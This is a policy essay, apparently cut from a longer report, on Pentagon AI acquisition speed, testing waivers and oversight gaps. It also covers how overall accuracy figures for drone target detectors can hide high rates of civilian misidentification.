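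The January AI strategy prioritizes speed. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also directs the Pentagon to update systems faster than an enemy can adapt. According to the simple model, this is the right aim as long as the updates work. The strategy requires the Pentagon to measure speed, usage and effect on missions, but has no general requirement to measure accuracy under attack.

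The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations under the strategy, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and robust AI but named no office to ensure this and directed no money to it. The office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

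Responsibility for AI and drones has also moved several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes how the Pentagon's AI chief stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth ordered a new manager for unmanned systems. In the autumn of 2026 he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the next steps towards it. These changes make it harder to keep and score forecasts for the years it takes to learn whether they are any good.

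In the annual defence act for 2026, Congress required a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the act sets no minimum performance level and defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. A detector on a specialised drone might have fewer. The act also requires security rules that cover tampering by adversaries, but the Pentagon must weigh them against the harm that delay could cause.

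Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these approvals for an urgent military need. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 act gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell Congress about each waiver and why it was granted. Drafts of the 2027 act included more provisions on autonomous weapons and AI purchases.

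America's allies have similar rules. NATO's AI strategy calls for testing throughout a system's life, and Britain's JSP 936, a defence ministry directive from November 2024, covers the quality, safety and security of AI over the same period. Both let individual programmes decide how accurate a detector must be under attack.

### Objections to relying on forecasts

A contract needs a definite number, so a forecast of 55% to 80% can end up in it as 67.5%, which looks more exact than the forecast is. Some safety standards avoid such numbers. Lohn cites an American military standard according to which historical data cannot be used to determine the probability that a software function will fail. That caution suits rare programming faults better than a detector that misses 15% of trucks, because testers can count errors that common. It does apply to predicting an opponent's next move. Contracts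 should therefore use rates that testers can measure, and planners should keep guesses about the opponent in separate scenarios.

Forecasting could also slow an urgent purchase. Under Hegseth's strategy, the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect systems, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports a further push in November to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long the army will use the system. If it needs a drone for a year, a two-week test is worthwhile if it raises average accuracy from 57% to just over 59%. If it needs the drone only for the next six weeks, the test would have to raise accuracy to 86%.

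An army in a hurry can buy a first batch immediately and make further orders depend on tests of that batch. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can be self-defeating because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then work around it. They are writing about general AI models, but the same could happen with a detector that repeatedly mistakes haystacks for targets and sends drones after them.

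Secrecy is a harder problem, because an enemy who sees a forecast that accuracy will halve under nets learns which material to buy. Kunertova recommends that NATO hide the details of its sensitive AI systems from opponents without weakening accountability inside the alliance. An army could follow this advice by publishing how it scores forecasts and keeping the conditions and results classified. Independent testers would then need secure rooms to check the results, but GAO found that the Pentagon's testing office had lost some of its secure rooms.

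People might also use a good forecast as an excuse for poor oversight. An officer who has read that a detector is 95% accurate may approve its targets without looking. Kuntz calls this tendency automation bias and expects it to be strong under time pressure. But she argues that people need accuracy figures to oversee a system properly, because a person who has seconds to decide and does not know how often the system is wrong adds little protection. Which effect is stronger would depend on how the army presents the figures. The army could test this by adding known errors to the detector's output during exercises and counting how many the officers catch.

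Kuntz opposes a new legal requirement for "meaningful" human control over each target because she thinks it would make defence against a large attack too slow. Supporters of the requirement argue that software will make unacceptable mistakes however accurate it is, because it may not understand the situation around a target. A forecast can estimate how many mistakes to expect, but it cannot settle this disagreement, because people still have to decide which mistakes they would accept.

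### When an average hides errors against civilians

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and not to attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging either. Take a detector that finds 85% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles:

| | Busy supply road | Same road after most trucks have left |
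|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 100 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Trucks flagged | 85 | 17 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 38 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 98% |
| Civilian share of flagged vehicles | 31% | 70% |

When military trucks leave an area, the overall accuracy of a detector meant to flag them can rise slightly, because it classifies civilian vehicles more reliably than trucks. But most of the vehicles it flags may now be civilian. Both effects come from the change in traffic and not from the detector, so a forecast of its performance also has to predict the mix of military and civilian vehicles.

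A reviewer who checks every flagged vehicle and catches 90% of the errors would leave about four civilian vehicles marked as targets on either road. One who catches half would leave about 20. The planner therefore needs a forecast of how accurate the detector and reviewer will be together, at the speed they will have to work.

The 2% figure can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 60 of the 1,900 civilian vehicles are buses, and the detector flags 20 buses and 18 other civilian vehicles. It flags 2% of civilian vehicles overall but a third of the buses. A bus also carries more people than a car, so counting vehicles understates the harm.

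Buyers can set a separate false-alarm limit for each type of civilian vehicle, but rare types need many test images. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1% of buses, a tester needs about 300 independent examples with no errors. The tests also have to include buses in snow, at night and partly hidden by trees. Testers have to repeat them after each update, since training a model to find trucks under nets may also teach it to flag a bus under a tarpaulin.
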